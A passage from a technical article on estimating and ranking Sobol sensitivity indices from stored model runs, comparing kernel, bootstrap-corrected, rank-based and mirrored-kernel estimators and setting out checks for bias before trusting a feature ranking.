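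A weight also has the same role in every run, but a pixel has the same role in every image only if the images are aligned. The handwritten digits are all centred and scaled to the same size. In ordinary photographs, the pixel in the top left corner may show sky in one picture and a cat in the next, so its average importance over many pictures means little. Hoyt and Owen suggest that such data may need a different approach. Masks over a single image avoid this problem because each cell always covers the same part of the picture.

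Tokens have no natural order, so dividing them into ranges makes no sense. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) describes a method that replaces a token with similar tokens, its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, and measures how much the distribution of the model's outputs changes. The resulting score describes one prompt and is not a Sobol index. To estimate Sobol indices from such replacements, an analyst would have to vary all the tokens independently and give each possible replacement its own bin.

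For masks that keep or remove a token, two bins are enough. The main effect has only two values, one per bin, so there is no partition bias. But the screening rule fails with two bins because the noise is very skewed. The estimate for an irrelevant token can hardly fall below −1/N, while its positive errors can be many times larger. A threshold of four estimated standard deviations would let through about 4% of irrelevant tokens, or 44 in a text of 1,000.

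## Which corrections and checks make a ranking trustworthy?

A correction reduces the bias of an estimate, and a check shows how much error remains. Smoothing bias, noise bias and random scatter need different checks. A bootstrap confidence interval, the most familiar check, can miss smoothing bias completely.

### The bootstrap bandwidth, step by step

Solís designed this correction to undo the underestimate that cross-validation causes in strong inputs. It works on one input at a time:

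1. Fit the main effect with the cross-validated bandwidth and subtract the curve from the outputs. The differences are the residuals.
2. Centre the residuals and divide each one by the typical size of the scatter at its input value, so that all have the same spread.
3. Create an artificial output for every run by adding a randomly drawn residual, scaled back to the local spread, to the fitted curve. Repeat this to get 100 artificial samples with the original input values.
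4. Choose a trial bandwidth h, fit a curve to each artificial sample and average the 100 curves.
5. Try other values of h and keep the one whose average curve comes closest to the original outputs.
6. Divide the variance of that average curve by the variance of Y.

The table shows the average estimates for the eight-input g-Sobol function with 100 runs.

| Input | True index | Cross-validation | Bootstrap | Bootstrap, fourth-order kernel |
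|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.716 | 0.646 | 0.724 | 0.727 |
| X2 | 0.179 | 0.155 | 0.174 | 0.183 |
| X3 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| X4 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.027 |

The correction reduced the bias in X1's estimate from −0.070 to +0.008, but X1 would have ranked first without it. The order of X3 and X4 was in doubt, and the correction left them nearly tied, at 0.0294 and 0.0293. Narrower windows restore the part of an estimate that smoothing removed, but they can't remove the noise bias in X4's.

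The bootstrap can also overshoot. With the fourth-order kernel and 300 runs, the estimated index of X1 was 0.012 too low with cross-validation and 0.009 too high with the bootstrap. In the flood model, the bootstrap raised the index of the river's flow rate from 0.372 to 0.405, further from the 0.355 that direct simulation gives.

How the correction works is less clear than the table suggests. The correction's median bandwidth for X1 at 100 runs was 0.005, compared with 0.051 for cross-validation. A window that narrow contains only one or two runs besides the one at its centre, depending on how the software scales the kernel. Solís explains that the narrow window overfits the curve, which raises the curve's variance and therefore the index.

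The six steps don't quite produce the published increase. Each artificial sample is the cross-validated curve plus fresh noise. Averaging 100 fitted curves cancels almost all of the noise and leaves the cross-validated curve, smoothed a second time. More smoothing moves a pronounced curve further from the data, so step 5 selects a bandwidth close to zero, which accounts for the 0.005. But that bandwidth returns the cross-validated curve plus noise with about a hundredth of the variance of the scatter. This would raise the index of X1 by about 0.003, whereas the published increase is 0.078.

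Fitting the narrow window to the original outputs instead would raise the indices too much. At X2's median bandwidth of 0.012, the leftover scatter would add at least 0.15 to its index, but the published bias is −0.005, so the software probably does something the description omits. Anyone using the method should first test it on a function with known indices.

### A rank-based estimator with no bandwidth

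Gamboa and colleagues avoid the choice of bandwidth by adapting a correlation coefficient that the statistician Sourav Chatterjee introduced. Sort the runs by the value of input i, and multiply each output by the output of the next run in the sorted list:

estimate of S_i = [ (1/n) Σ Y_(j)·Y_(j+1) − Ȳ² ] / s_Y²

Here Y_(j) is the output of the run with the j-th smallest input value, s_Y² is the sample variance with divisor n, and the last run's partner is the first. In an example from Agnès Lagnoux's 2022 conference slides on the method, five runs sorted by input have the outputs 3, 8, 5, 9 and −4. The five products average 12.2, the squared mean is 17.64 and the variance is 21.36, so the estimate is −0.25. (Five runs are far too few, but the example shows that estimates can be negative.)

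Two neighbours in the sorted list have nearly the same value of X_i and independent values of everything else, so they form an approximate pick-freeze pair from the stored data, without new runs. The neighbours get closer together as n grows, with no tuning. The formula also never multiplies an output by itself, so it avoids the noise bias that such products cause in the kernel estimator.

A small smoothing bias remains because neighbours aren't identical. For any two numbers, the product ab equals (a² + b²)/2 − (a − b)²/2. If a and b are the heights of the main effect at neighbouring points, their product falls short of the average square by half the squared difference. Chhaibi, Gamboa and Pellegrini (2026), in *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis*, prove that the estimates are approximately normally distributed around

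S_i − Δ_n / (2·Var(Y))

where Δ_n is the average squared difference in the main effect between neighbours. If the input is uniformly distributed and the main effect is smooth, with the same height at both ends, the bias is about −E[m_i′²]/(n²·Var(Y)). This is similar to the smoothing bias of a kernel whose bandwidth is only about 1/n.

The original central limit theorem of Gamboa and colleagues required the model to have two bounded derivatives in X_i, and a 2023 erratum corrected its variance formula. Chhaibi and colleagues prove the result above assuming only that the output is bounded and the input has no repeated values. Even if the main effect has kinks or a few jumps, the bias becomes negligible compared with the scatter, because only one pair of neighbours straddles each jump.

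The rank-based estimator helps with the earlier comparison of a threshold feature and a gradual one, whose true indices are 0.32 and 0.30. A kernel estimator with a bandwidth of a tenth of the range put them in the wrong order. With 1,000 runs, the rank-based estimator underestimates the first index by about 0.4% and the second by about 0.6% on average, mostly because it pairs the largest input value with the smallest. Its expected estimates are 0.319 and 0.298, which are in the correct order.

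### How the rank-based estimator compares with pick-freeze

Gamboa and colleagues compared pick-freeze with a rank-based estimator on a six-input g-Sobol function, using 700 runs for each method and 500 repetitions. Pick-freeze required splitting its 700 runs into seven sets of 100. For the strongest input, the mean squared error was 0.0096 with pick-freeze and 0.0010 with the rank-based estimator. Across all six inputs and three different numbers of runs, the rank-based error was between 10% and 18% of the pick-freeze error.

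The comparison used the covariance formula for pick-freeze, which is inefficient for small indices, and four of the six true indices are below 0.12. Owen's Correlation 2 would probably have narrowed the gap for those four. The rank-based estimates were also too noisy to order the two weakest inputs, whose true indices are about 0.051 and 0.038, because the typical error of each estimate was 0.04.

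The rank-based estimator's scatter comes from pairing each run with only one neighbour. For an irrelevant input, its standard error is about 1/√n, or 0.032 with 1,000 runs, roughly three times that of the binning estimator with 50 bins. *Efficiency of the averaged rank-based estimator for first order Sobol index inference* (Klein and Rochet, 2023) reduces this error by also pairing each run with more distant neighbours (the second-next, the third-next and so on) and averaging the results. With enough neighbours, the variance approaches the theoretical minimum.

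However, the bias grows with the lag. In a test with Y = sin(5X) plus noise, the bias had the same sign at every lag, so averaging couldn't cancel it. The number of lags therefore acts like a bandwidth. Klein and Rochet set it to the cube root of the number of runs, which gives 10 lags for 1,000 runs.

A rank-based estimate can fail even with one lag. In one example, the input has an exponential distribution and the main effect is x² − 3x. The largest input values are far apart, and the effect is steepest there. The bias stayed high in large samples. An analyst with a feature such as income should check the gaps between its largest values before trusting a rank-based estimate.

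### The mirrored kernel and its bandwidth

da Veiga and colleagues keep the kernel but remove the noise bias and the edge error. They estimate the average squared main effect as an average over all pairs of different runs j and k:

Y_j·Y_k·K_h(X_k − X_j) / f(X_j)

Here f is the input density and K_h is the kernel with bandwidth h. Subtracting Ȳ² and dividing by the variance gives the index. The window extends to the right of X_j when X_j is in the lower half of the range and to the left when it is in the upper half. A one-sided window needs some negative weights, because otherwise the slope of the main effect would shift every average.

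Their rule chooses the bandwidth to estimate the index accurately rather than to fit the curve well. They first fit a smooth surrogate to the stored runs, using all the inputs together and a rule-of-thumb bandwidth. With Gaussian kernels and uniform inputs, a formula gives the surrogate's average squared main effect exactly. They then evaluate the surrogate at the original input values, apply the mirrored kernel to these outputs, and choose the bandwidth whose estimate is closest to the exact value.

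This avoids the mismatch that makes cross-validated windows too wide. But the surrogate is also a kernel estimate, so it can flatten a fast wave before the calibration begins. At a common rule-of-thumb bandwidth for 1,000 uniform inputs, about 0.08 of the range, a wave with three cycles across the range keeps only a third of its height. The calibration rule also compares just two numbers, so it can select a bandwidth at which bias and chance error happen to cancel.

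In large samples, the mirrored kernel estimator has lower variance than the single-lag rank estimator for weak inputs and higher variance for strong ones. By the formulas that Klein and Rochet list, the two variances are equal at an index of about 0.45 if the main effect is a sine wave, the scatter around it is constant, and the analyst first subtracts the mean output.

Cross-validation is still used to choose kernel bandwidths. The experiments in *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) include kernel estimators whose bandwidths minimise the leave-one-out error of the regression curve. Choosing bandwidths this way can make kernel estimators look worse in a comparison than they need to.

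### Why bootstrap intervals can miss the bias

The ordinary bootstrap draws n runs with replacement from the n stored runs, recomputes the index, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results estimates the scatter but doesn't reveal smoothing bias, because every resample is smoothed with the same window and loses about the same share of the index. In the fast-wave experiment of Castellan and colleagues, the bias was about six times the standard deviation or more, so an interval of two standard deviations on either side of the estimate would almost never have contained the true index.

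Bootstrapping can reveal noise bias. Resampling duplicates some runs, which leaves fewer distinct outputs in each window, so the average bootstrap estimate is higher than the original estimate. For a kernel estimator with a fixed bandwidth, the difference roughly equals the noise bias.

The ordinary bootstrap is unusable for rank-based estimators because it draws some runs more than once. A run that appears twice becomes its own neighbour, and the formula multiplies its output by itself. About 37% of the neighbouring pairs in a resample are duplicates of this kind, so an irrelevant input gets an average bootstrap index of about 0.37 instead of 0.

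Lin and Han (2023), in *On the failure of the bootstrap for Chatterjee's rank correlation*, found the same problem in the coefficient from which the Sobol version derives. They proved that the bootstrap fails when the two variables are independent and used simulations for other cases. Nominal 95% intervals centred on the original estimate contained the true value in 0% of samples. Recentring them on the bootstrap average raised coverage to between 77% and 92%, still too low. Dette and Kroll (2023), in *A Simple Bootstrap for Chatterjee's Rank Correlation*, prove that drawing fewer than n runs per resample, few enough that duplicates are rare, solves the problem for that coefficient.

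### The probability that one feature outranks another

Separate intervals for two features don't show how certain their order is, because the two estimates use the same runs and their errors may be correlated. Guo and colleagues handle this by resampling whole rows, which keeps each prompt's original, swapped and zeroed outputs together. For the transformer components described earlier, they drew 1,000 resamples and counted how often component a had a higher index than component b. This approach works for any estimator suited to the bootstrap, as long as all features use the same resampled rows.

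A result of 97% means that feature a came first in 97% of the resamples. Only if the estimates are close to unbiased is this also the probability that a truly ranks higher. In the earlier two-wave example, a shared bandwidth of 0.05 would put the wrong feature first in virtually every resample.

A formula can replace the resampling for some estimators. da Veiga and colleagues prove a joint central limit theorem for all the first-order indices, including their covariances. An analyst can use it to calculate the standard error of the gap between any two indices. Gamboa and colleagues left the joint theorem for the rank-based estimator to later work. Chhaibi and colleagues prove one for several outputs that share an input, but ranking inputs requires a theorem for several inputs and one output.

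Ranking the 121 cells of a heatmap involves 7,260 pairwise comparisons. If all the cells were equally important, testing each pair at the 5% level would still flag about 363 pairs as different. Comparing only the top cell with the others reduces this to 120 tests. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, then requires a gap of about 3.3 standard errors.

### A checking procedure, applied to two waves

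The two waves are a good test because the correct answer is known. Feature a has three cycles and a true index of 0.35, and feature b has one cycle and a true index of 0.30. Suppose the remaining variance comes from normally distributed scatter that doesn't interact with either feature.

**1. Pick-freeze is preferable when the analyst can query the model directly.** It needs no bandwidth and no smooth main effect. According to *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis*, its central limit theorem holds if the output has a finite fourth moment. If the analyst can hold the other sources of variation fixed, they cancel in Jansen's formula, and the gap between a and b reaches twice its standard error with about 425 rows, which take about 1,275 forward passes. Without interactions, the total and first-order indices are equal, so the same estimates give both rankings.

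**2. Bandwidth sweep.** When only stored data are available, this check estimates every index at a range of bandwidths, using the same bandwidth for all features each time. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 runs and a Gaussian kernel, ignoring the edges. The next step explains the dummy.

| Bandwidth h | Feature a | Feature b | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.384 | 0.339 | 0.056 |
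| 0.01 | 0.356 | 0.319 | 0.028 |
| 0.022 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.148 | 0.276 | 0.006 |
| 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.204 | 0.003 |

The order changes at 0.022, so the ranking depends on the bandwidth. The order at smaller bandwidths seems more believable. Between 0.022 and 0.05, feature a loses half its index and feature b loses less than a tenth, which means that a has the steeper main effect and smoothing lowers its index more.

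**3. A dummy input can correct for noise bias.** Shuffling a real feature's values among the runs creates a dummy with no link to the output. Its index must be estimated with the same bandwidth as the features, because a separate cross-validated bandwidth would probably be wide and hide the noise. If D is the dummy's average index over many shuffles, (estimate − D)/(1 − D) removes most of the noise bias from a feature's estimate. At h = 0.01, this gives 0.337 for a and 0.299 for b. The dummy can't be used to measure smoothing bias, because its main effect is flat. With thousands of features, the irrelevant ones can serve as dummies, as in the screening rule.

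Smoothing bias is proportional to h² at small bandwidths, so two rows of the table are enough to remove most of it. After the noise correction, feature a has an index of 0.337 at h = 0.01 and 0.347 at h = 0.005. Halving the bandwidth cuts the bias to a quarter, so the estimate at zero bandwidth is (4 × 0.347 − 0.337)/3 = 0.350. This extrapolation increases the scatter, so it works best with a large sample.

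**4. Comparison with a rank-based estimate.** With 1,000 runs, smoothing lowers the rank-based index of a by about 0.0001 and b's by even less. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.03. If the analyst had used a kernel with a bandwidth of h = 0.05, the estimate of 0.148 for a would be more than six standard errors below the rank-based one, a clear sign of bandwidth bias.

**5. Reporting an unresolved order.** Detecting the bias is easier than determining which feature ranks first. With 1,000 stored runs, the gap between the rank-based estimates averages 0.05, with a standard error of 0.044, so b would rank first in about 13% of samples. Averaging ten lags reduces this to about 8%. The analyst should therefore report that each feature explains roughly a third of the variance and that their order is unresolved. The single-lag estimator needs about 3,100 runs before the expected gap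 is twice its standard error.
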